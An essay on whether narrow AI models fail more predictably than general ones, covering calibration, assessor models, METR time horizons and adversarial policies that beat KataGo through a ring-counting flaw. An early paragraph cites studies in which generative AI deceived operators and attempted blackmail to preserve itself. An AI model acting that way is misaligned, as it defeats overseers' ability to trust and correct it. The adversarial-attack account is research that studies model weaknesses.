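# Do narrow, specialized AI models fail more predictably than general models at the edge of their competence?

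## The claim that narrow models fail predictably, and how to test it

A narrow AI model performs one task or serves one field, such as matching faces, reading handwriting or predicting the shape of a protein. A general model, today usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handles many tasks and fields and will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Both tend to make more mistakes at the boundary, the region where inputs stop resembling those the developers built and tested the model for.

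Many researchers and policy writers favor narrow models for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, partly on the grounds that people understand how these models fail better than they understand how general models fail. Predictable failures are not necessarily less frequent. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is wrong every day, but its owner soon learns to subtract two. A second thermometer that is ten degrees off on one day in twenty, at random, and exact on the rest has a quarter of the average error, but it is unsafe to use on a sick child because its owner can't tell when it is wrong.

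### Two claims under one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the popular version of this claim in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, a short argument in the New York Times. He cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators, tried blackmail when its survival was under threat, and responded in a way that could lead to murder. He argues that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and the software that drives Waymo's cars "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower."

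This is an exclusion claim: it holds that a narrow model cannot commit certain kinds of failure at all. For AlphaFold it is plainly true. The program's output is a set of positions for atoms, and no arrangement of atoms amounts to a blackmail letter. But the argument gives no help to a biologist who wants to know which of those positions are wrong. That biologist needs a characterization claim, to the effect that people know in advance which failures a narrow model does have. (Marcus also holds, in *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025), that narrow tools are often more effective. That is a claim about accuracy, and it could be true of a system whose rare errors baffle everyone.)

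Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make the characterization claim directly, using police technology as their case. They point out that developers of a narrow tool have to define the task beforehand, collect examples labeled with the right answers, and train the model to reduce a loss function, which measures the gap between its outputs and those answers. The developers therefore measure error as they build the tool. Because the space of inputs and outputs is bounded, Relins and Birks write, "error rates are calculable and failure cases identifiable." An auditor can split the error rate by ethnicity, gender or age, and a finding about face matching in one police force is informative for another because the task is the same. A general model's summary of a witness statement can't be audited this way, because an omission can mislead even if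 every fact is right, and there is no agreed standard for a good summary.

Relins and Birks also concede that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice rules out any guarantee of safety, and that a narrow system could be "wrong in ways that were hard to anticipate." The task definition fixed what counted as a right answer, which lets an evaluator count errors after they happen. Predicting those errors takes more, and Relins and Birks move from counting to predicting rather quickly.

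Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, reaches a similar preference through system safety, an engineering discipline that studies hazards in whole systems of machines, people and procedures. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) describes general-purpose AI as the extreme case of the "curse of flexibility." Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as physical machines are, so its makers keep adding functions and patches until the only constraint left is how much people can understand. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe prefers less complex models, which engineers can design around.

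Dobbe also distinguishes reliability from safety. Weather models in aviation produce wrong forecasts, but the errors are usually tolerable because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. A component whose failures people expect can be safer than a more accurate one whose failures surprise them. But "lower complexity" does not mean "narrow." AlphaFold has a single job, yet it is a deep neural network, and nobody can simply read how it works from its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Dobbe's argument for simple components therefore applies only partly to AlphaFold.

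Other advocates of narrow AI base their case on preventing loss of control of autonomous agents, rather than on known failures. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Training an agent on a limited dataset for one task restricts its intelligence, and confining it to the controls of a car restricts its means to act. They conclude that such agents might operate safely if these limits make loss of control unlikely enough, though narrow agents could still collude. A car that brakes for shadows could meet this standard, because the argument concerns loss of control rather than whether errors are predictable.

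In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a related case for "Tool AI," systems that stay controllable because they avoid combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre comes closest to distinguishing the two claims, writing that narrow AI "has predictable scope and behavior but can have unpredictable results." A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess. Aguirre also accepts that superhuman narrow systems, because they are narrow, may have weak spots in edge cases or weak spots that others can exploit. So Aguirre, a committed advocate of narrow AI, accepts the exclusion claim but does not come close to making the characterization claim.

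### What would have to be true

A simple model that reads single handwritten digits from postcodes on envelopes illustrates the premises of the characterization claim. Its developers can define its scope as one digit in dark ink on a light background. Testers can cover that scope by collecting thousands of digits from real envelopes and counting the misreadings. Staff can recognize inputs from outside the scope, such as letters or stamps, and keep them away from the model. The outputs are also limited to ten digits, so only ninety confusions are possible (a 1 read as a 7, a 7 read as a 1, and so on), and a table can record how often each occurs.

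The claim is hard to dispute where all of this holds, but the premises establish less than they seem to. A bounded set of inputs can still be too large to test. If the image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of gray, there are about 10^1888 possible inputs, and testers can try only a negligible fraction of them. They test a sample instead, which supports conclusions about the stream of envelopes it came from. A kind of smudge that appears once in 10,000 digits will be missing from a test of 1,000 digits about nine times in ten. Similarly, when the outputs are bounded, the table with ninety cells lists every possible confusion but doesn't show which envelopes will be misread.

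Narrowness may even make failures at the boundary worse. The digit reader was trained only on digits, so it has no category for a letter B, and the closest match it has is an 8. A model with broader training could at least identify the B as a letter. Aguirre raises this problem for driving, which is nominally a narrow task but requires extensive knowledge of the world before a car is reliable enough for the road. Marcus, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, said driverless cars handle familiar things better than unfamiliar ones. He gave the example of a Tesla that would have run into someone holding a temporary stop sign if no one had been attending to the car. This is consistent with the praise for Waymo, because a car that will never attempt blackmail can still misread a stop sign.

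A narrow model may also learn the wrong thing and score well anyway. Suppose that every 9 in the training set came from one sorting office, whose scanner left a gray edge on the image. The model can then identify 9s by the edge alone, and a test set from the same office will not reveal the problem. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research program on anticipating AI failures, lists such effects in image classifiers among the hazards that leave users dependent on luck. Models that read chest X-rays are a well-known case. Relins and Birks argue that developers of a narrow tool can vary its inputs systematically, see which ones affect the output, and catch a false cue before release. That works when a developer looks at the result and recognizes the cue as false, which is easy for a gray edge but not for a faint difference in texture between two scanners.

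Many classifiers also have to choose an answer, because they divide a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of outputs. The digit reader's list has no entry for "not a digit," so it has to label the B as a digit, quite possibly as an 8 with high confidence. Bengio and colleagues attribute excess confidence to the way models are trained. Several explanations often fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training methods do not penalize a model for putting all its weight on one of them, so its prediction is more confident than the data warrant. Developers can add a way to abstain, but a bounded list of outputs does not automatically include one.

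### Ways of being narrow, and kinds of boundary

How far the premises hold depends on how a model became narrow. The digit reader and AlphaFold are narrow by construction because their developers trained them from the start on one task, with fixed kinds of input and output. A model is narrow by further training when developers take a general model and continue training it on one field's data, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital's language model might start out this way. A model is narrow by deployment when a company leaves a general model's weights unchanged but confines it to one job using written instructions, filters, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them.

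The exclusion claim is strongest for models built to be narrow and weakest for general models deployed for a narrow task. A bank's customer assistant that runs on a general model can still write poetry or malware if its instructions fail to constrain it. Relins and Birks write that a general model's dispositions "travel with the model into every system built upon it," and that tailored packaging can make a tool look purpose-built. The characterization claim is also weaker for these systems, because the possible errors in free text can't be listed in a table the way a classifier's ninety possible confusions can.

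Some designs fall between narrow and general. Bengio and colleagues mention distilling a narrow model from a general one, which means training it on the general model's outputs. Aguirre imagines a developer who spends half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on a small range of tasks, so that broad competence supports the special skill. That design addresses the worry about the letter B, but it brings back some of the open-endedness that narrowness was supposed to remove.

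The edge of a model's competence includes three kinds of input that call for different defenses. Out-of-scope inputs are of a kind the developers never meant the system to handle, such as a letter B given to a digit reader. Under distribution shift, the inputs are of the intended kind, but their statistics differ from those of the training data. For example, a digit reader trained on American envelopes might be used in Germany, where many people write the 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like an American 7. The third kind is rare or hostile inputs within the system's scope, such as a 4 half washed away by rain or a digit deliberately drawn so that the system misreads it.

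A filter that detects letters won't stop the model from misreading German 1s. More test data from ordinary German envelopes will fix those errors but reveal little about what a forger can do, because a forger searches for inputs that cause failures, while a test sample includes them only by chance.

### Four tests of predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* carefully defines what it means to anticipate failures. Its opening example has six self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5% over a mix of journeys. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on how foggy it is, and two more cars' on both together. For the last two, neither feature helps much in predicting failures. A passenger with a map and a weather forecast can decide when to take the winding-road car, but has little more than the 62.5% average to go on with the last two.

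The formal version asks how well the best available predictor can do. Let i be the input, s the system, u the user and v the outcome, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let F be the set of predictors that someone can afford to build with a given amount of data and computing, and let S be a penalty for the distance between a predicted probability and the outcome. Unpredictability is then the smallest average penalty that any member of F can reach:

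Q = min over p in F of E[ S( p(v | i, s, u), v ) ]

Predictability depends on who is predicting, so a pattern of failure that users cannot see may be plain to a researcher with more data. Chance also limits predictability. If every case has a 70% chance of success and nothing distinguishes the cases, the best forecast is 70% each time, and with a squared-difference penalty Q cannot fall below 0.21. Predictability is also not enough on its own, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, with Q equal to zero. To address this, the paper proposes a "validity envelope," the largest range of conditions in which performance stays above one threshold and prediction error stays below another. An operator can run the system inside the envelope and switch it off outside.

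For judging actual systems the definition needs breaking up, since "predictable" can refer to quite different things. Four tests cover them.

1. Can people forecast the error rate in a new setting, such as another hospital or another city, from results in the old ones?
2. Can anyone pick out the individual cases that the system will get wrong, before relying on its answers?
3. Do developers and users know beforehand what kinds of error can occur?
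4. Does a failure show when it happens? If a wrong output carries no refusal, warning or low confidence score, it is a silent failure.

A system can pass one of these and fail the others. If the digit reader misread one digit in ten at random in every country, we could easily forecast its error rate but not which digits it would misread. In the German case, a well-traveled postal worker could predict that the reader would mistake 1s for 7s, but not how often.

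Aguirre's standard for safety guarantees is useful for error rates. It requires a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. When a model moves to a new setting, the estimate usually stays the same but the reason to believe it no longer holds. Kinds of error need separate attention because some do more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of failures in AI agents as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic, so even an accurate forecast of the error rate may be of little help in predicting harm.

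*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three ways to predict a system's individual errors: human judgment, the system's own confidence score, and a separate model that learns from the system's past successes and failures. Each can use the input alone or the output as well. Seeing the output makes prediction easier, but a passenger deciding whether to get into a self-driving car needs the prediction before the trip starts.

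### Calibration, AUROC and a worked example

The usual tool for spotting individual errors is the confidence score, and its usefulness depends on two properties. One is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and subtracts that average from 1, so a perfect score is 1.

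AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not on the percentages themselves. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When AUROC is applied to confidence, the positive cases are correct answers and the negative cases are wrong ones. Medical papers also apply it to sick and healthy patients, where it measures how well a model tells the two groups apart. A high value in that setting is not evidence that anyone can foresee the model's mistakes.

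Suppose two systems each process 1,000 cases and flag 250 of them as doubtful. System A's flags closely match its errors, while System B flags cases at random.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in total | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong answers among the 250 flagged | 180 | about 25 |
| Wrong answers among the 750 unflagged | 20 (2.7%) | about 75 (10%) |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.91 | 0.5 |

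B is more accurate than A, with 90% of its answers correct against 80%. But if an office has the staff to check 250 cases and correct any errors they find, A leaves 20 errors and B leaves 75, all of them silent. Without those checks, A leaves 200 errors and B leaves 100, so predictable failure is an advantage only when someone can act on the prediction.

The AUROC for A can be worked out by counting. A's flag marks 90% of the wrong answers and 70 of the 800 right ones (just under 9%), so when one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, usually only the wrong one is flagged.

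Calibration can favor the model whose confidence scores are less useful for finding errors. Suppose B gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose A gives 99% confidence to its unflagged answers and 90% to its flagged ones, of which only 28% are right. A's calibration score is then 0.83, against 1 for B. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, also favors B at this point, at 0.09 against 0.17 for A (lower is better). But someone with the test results can easily correct A's scores by relabeling the flagged answers 28% and the rest 97%, which lowers its Brier score to 0.07. Relabeling can't help B, because all its answers would still share the same score.

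The repair requires test results from the setting where A will be used. In a new hospital or country, the number of unflagged errors might rise from 20 to 100 while the labels still showed 97%.

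## How predictable the errors of general language models are

Developers of a model that reads digits on envelopes can test it on more envelopes, but nobody can test a general language model on everything its users might ask. The same model may get a sum, a legal question and a travel plan. People have to anticipate its errors without complete test results, and a narrow model fails more predictably only if its errors are easier to anticipate than the general model's.

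### A study of 32 older models

The best-known evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. The rest were trained further to follow instructions, in many cases with human ratings of their answers.

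The models attempted five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and reworking information (for example, turning a patient's history into an alphabetical list of drugs). The researchers wrote 15 versions of the instructions for each kind of task. They also rated each question's difficulty as the percentage of ordinary people who would be expected to fail it. They based the ratings on countable features, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram, and used a survey to relate those counts to people's expectations. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a difficulty of about 35%, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" about 50%.

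How hard humans find a question was a fair guide to whether the models would answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues also looked for a range of difficulty where users wouldn't need to check for errors, because the questions were either so easy that a model never failed or so hard that it always declined to answer. They found almost none. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly on medium and hard questions, and errors on easy ones remained. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

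The study classed responses as correct, incorrect or "avoidant," which covered refusals, hedges and text that didn't answer the question. Avoidance dropped sharply from the raw models to the instruction-trained ones and almost disappeared in GPT-4, and incorrect answers replaced much of it. Avoidance also did not rise reliably with difficulty, which it would have done if models had declined the questions they were likely to get wrong.

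This was a smaller loss of caution than it sounds, because much of the early avoidance was stray text rather than an admission of ignorance. But users can see that stray text is not an answer, whereas they get no sign of failure when the name of a plausible but wrong city replaces it.

Rewording a question affected instruction-trained models less than models without that training, though wording still mattered in some cases at every level of difficulty. Some wordings did unusually well on hard questions but worse on easy ones. Someone who chooses a wording because it worked on a hard question could therefore get more mistakes on easy ones.

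### What later models changed

The Nature study left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, both of which are now common. Software that passes a sum to a calculator can reliably add 100-digit numbers, so the addition results are mostly of historical interest.

In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in four newer systems from 2024, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the problems persisted but not how common they were. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities of general models as "jagged." Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble counting the objects in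 a picture and recovering from basic mistakes in long tasks.

By November 2026 the weak spots looked different again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are much harder than anagrams, so general models have clearly improved. But if each generation fails at different tasks, experience with last year's model may be a poor guide to where this year's will fail.

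### How an assessor forecasts a single answer

A user with one question in hand needs a forecast for that question. An assessor is a separate program that supplies one, usually before the language model has processed the question at all. Building and using it takes several steps:

1. Researchers run the language model on thousands of questions with known answers and mark each result 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
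2. They turn each question into a list of numbers that describes it, such as its length or the amount of arithmetic it requires.
3. A learning algorithm finds patterns that connect these descriptions with the marks. The result is a function that takes a new question's description and returns a probability of success.
4. The researchers compare its forecasts with the real results on questions they held back.
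5. An operator picks a threshold, perhaps 90%, and sends every question that scores below it to a person or to another model.

An assessor is itself a narrow model, with one task, a fixed form of input and a single number as output, so it also has limits to its competence. If all the chemistry questions in its training set came from one difficult exam, it may learn to predict failure from chemistry words and then reject easy chemistry questions. The way questions are described in step 2 matters a lot, because a description based on their wording will pick up quirks that are absent from the next set of questions.

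### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales meant to describe questions in terms that apply across different tests. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. In a classic puzzle about false beliefs, Sally looks for her marble in the basket where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

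Each scale has a written guide and three sample questions for every level. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions drawn from 20 benchmarks (standard test sets). On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

The same ratings yield an ability profile for a language model. To find its ability on one scale, the researchers take only the questions where no other demand is higher, work out the share it gets right at each level, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the results:

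P(success at demand d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here k sets how steeply the success rate falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times each, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

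A profile also gives a rough reason for a forecast. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is well above the second ability. Zhou and colleagues made their actual forecasts with random forests, though, which combine many decision trees. They trained a separate one for each of 15 language models, using the 19 ratings as input.

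On new questions from familiar tasks, the average AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.84. It was 0.81 when the researchers kept entire tasks out of the training data, and 0.75 when they kept out entire benchmarks. Forecasting from a model's average score alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, since every question gets the same forecast.

How the questions were described affected the forecasts. A second assessor, a small language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions instead of ratings, matched the random forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones. It needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it forecast, while the random forest trained in four seconds once the ratings existed.

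The results for individual models separate accuracy from predictability:

| Language model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's o1 made just over half as many errors as GPT-4o, but the assessor was worse at identifying them. Predictability also fell more on new benchmarks for reasoning models such as o1, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the assessor had little to learn from because the tests contained few questions hard enough that o1 was almost sure to fail. If so, harder test sets would help, but each new generation of models would need still harder ones.

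The AUROC of 0.84 probably also overstates how well the method works. The 20 benchmarks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and telling such easy and hard questions apart is easier than finding the three wrong answers in a set of fifty answers to similar questions about contracts.

The assessor did better on calibration. Its forecast probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks. So on an unfamiliar benchmark it could still estimate the total number of errors quite well, even though it was noticeably worse at predicting which answers would be wrong.

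### Scoring the model and the assessor together

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores each language model and its assessor as a pair. If assessors were ranked alone, the assessor of a model that always fails would come first, because it could be right every time by predicting failure.

They reject the questions one at a time, starting with the lowest forecast, and recalculate the language model's accuracy on the remaining questions after each rejection. Plotting this accuracy against the share of questions rejected gives an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve stays roughly flat if the assessor is useless but climbs quickly if the assessor is useful, because the questions rejected first are mostly ones the model would have got wrong.

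An operator who can tolerate errors in, say, 5% of answers looks for the smallest share of questions to reject that brings the error rate below that level. The share of questions still accepted is the "predictably valid region." PredictaBoard reports it for error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the area under the whole curve can serve as a single score across all limits.

In the previous section's worked example, System A got 200 of 1,000 cases wrong but flagged most of its errors, while System B got 100 wrong and flagged cases at random. If the operator can accept errors in at most 5% of the cases they keep, they can keep 750 of A's, of which 2.7% are wrong. They can't reliably keep any of B's, because about 10% of its remaining answers are wrong however many flagged cases they discard. If the limit is 15%, they can keep all 1,000 of B's cases but still only 750 of A's. The more predictable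 system therefore lets the operator keep more cases than the more accurate one only when the limit is strict.

PredictaBoard contains the results of 41 language models on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, and assessors train on part of these results. It tests the assessors on unfamiliar material with a second set of 5,761 reasoning questions, BIG-Bench Hard. An assessor may use the language model's internal activity as it processes a question, but not the model's answer. This rule saves the computation needed to generate answers that would be discarded, and it prevents wrong but persuasive answers from misleading the assessor.

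### How well people foresee errors

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own judgment. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarize several experiments that tested that judgment. In Carlini (2024), people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who had seen a model answer some questions expected too much of it on others, especially with larger models and when mistakes would have serious consequences. A natural explanation is that people judge a language model as they would judge a person. They expect a model that can solve an integral to be able to add two numbers, as a person could, but it may not be able to.

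Carlini's result can be reconciled with the Nature study's finding that human difficulty ratings predicted success. The questions rated in that study ranged from one-digit sums to hundred-digit ones. Ratings can distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones but still be of little help in predicting success among questions that look about equally hard.

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' answers and asked whether each was correct. Participants reliably caught wrong answers only on easy sums and on anagrams of a wider range of difficulty, both of which are quick to check. In general, they often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, even though they could tell the questions were hard. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. In another experiment summarized in PredictaBoard, Steyvers and colleagues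 (2025) found that explanations written by language models did not help people judge reliably whether a statement was true.

### Good curves and poor foresight

Forecasts for large groups of tasks are much more reliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR summarizes a model's limit by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve of the agent's success against human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

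Time horizons have grown steadily enough to allow forecasts. According to Newsroom America, they doubled about every four months in METR's original plot. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

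METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The longest horizons are especially uncertain because METR had few tasks of that length. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

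Task length also predicts difficulty better in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so giving an agent a 3-minute task instead of a 25-minute one does little to reduce the risk of failure.

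METR estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's data on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its curve gives a success rate of around 50% for each of these tasks.

A 50% forecast predicts the total number of successes very well, because the errors in single forecasts cancel out. If the tasks are a random sample of the same kind, 19 out of 20 batches of 1,000 such tasks should contain between about 470 and 530 successes.

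For a single task, 50% is the least informative forecast possible, and its average squared penalty is 0.25. A forecaster who knew which third each task belonged to would have a penalty of zero on two of the thirds and 0.25 on the mixed one (if GPT-5 succeeds there half the time), or about 0.08 overall. By this estimate, only a third of the uncertainty is chance, and the rest comes from missing information about the task. METR has that information because it ran every task six times, but someone with a new task doesn't.

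The kind of task helps predict whether a general model will fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, they finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Task length made less difference. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed since March.

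Because the agents' success rates differ between the two kinds of work, their overall rate can change with the mix of jobs even if the agents stay the same. An office that gave them equal numbers of monitoring and coding jobs would see 52% succeed. If coding grew to nine jobs in ten, the rate would fall to about 30%. A manager could predict that drop from the separate rates for monitoring and coding, but not from the overall average alone.

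In the evenly split office, the kind of job alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.77, about as well as the demand ratings did on unfamiliar benchmarks. Suppose the office now uses its agents only for monitoring, so that a general model has a narrow job. The success rate rises to 79% and no longer depends on the mix of work. But because every job now has the same label, the label's AUROC falls to 0.5, and the office needs another way to identify the 21% of jobs that will fail.

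## Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

Go should be almost as favorable a case as reading postcode digits for the claim that developers can characterize a narrow model's failures in advance. The rules never change, the whole position is visible, the final score determines the winner, and a program can play millions of test games against itself.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures and removes the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups an opponent could still capture.

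### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, is narrow because it was built only to play Go. Its neural network looks at a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. It learned to do both by playing tens of millions of games against itself, a method known as self-play.

A search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. From a position x, it follows the move c with the highest value of

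V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the estimated chance of winning, averaged over the positions examined so far after c, and P(c) is the probability the network gives c. N(x) and N(c) count the positions examined so far from x and from c onward, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors moves that look good, and the second favors plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most. Each step that adds a position to the tree is a "visit," so the number of visits per move measures how deeply KataGo searches.

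Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 search visits. At 512 visits, its rating would be about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of visits, at a similar rate for different networks, so a tester who knew a network's strength at one number of visits could forecast it at another.

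### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker's network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions that searched deeper, moving up whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

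The first attack took the equivalent of 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but the true chance was about 1%. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule defeated the attack but created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patched program couldn't do.

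The team then trained a new attacker against the patched version, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. This attacker also beat the unpatched version, winning 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Deeper search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Searching at ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

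This attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in over 2,300 games on a public server. Based on ratings, we would expect a very different result against KataGo. The standard formula gives the weaker player a winning chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. A weak professional, rated about 2,738, would have roughly one chance in 25,000 of beating KataGo at 512 visits. The attacker was far weaker than such a professional and played against KataGo at eight times as many visits.

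### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing it. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones link up into the ring. The attacker then encircles the ring and fills its liberties, the empty points next to it. For much of this time KataGo could save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, and someone who had played for only a few months might find the move. But KataGo typically plays elsewhere, estimating its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

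Wu offered an explanation in a comment on a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer information travels only between neighboring points. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total along a group. For example, if the total from the east is three and the next stone has one more liberty, the total passed west is four. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, which makes the group look much safer than it is.

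Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. Editing a position to break the ring removes the misjudgment, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. Large, vulnerable rings probably arise in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so learning a more complicated way to count would have improved the network's play very little.

Search can miss the mistake because it evaluates future positions with the same network. It reveals the danger only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, and the attacker learned to set longer traps. In a sample of games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, its last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When a more fully trained attacker faced KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from lost games,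 and it chose a losing move in all five.

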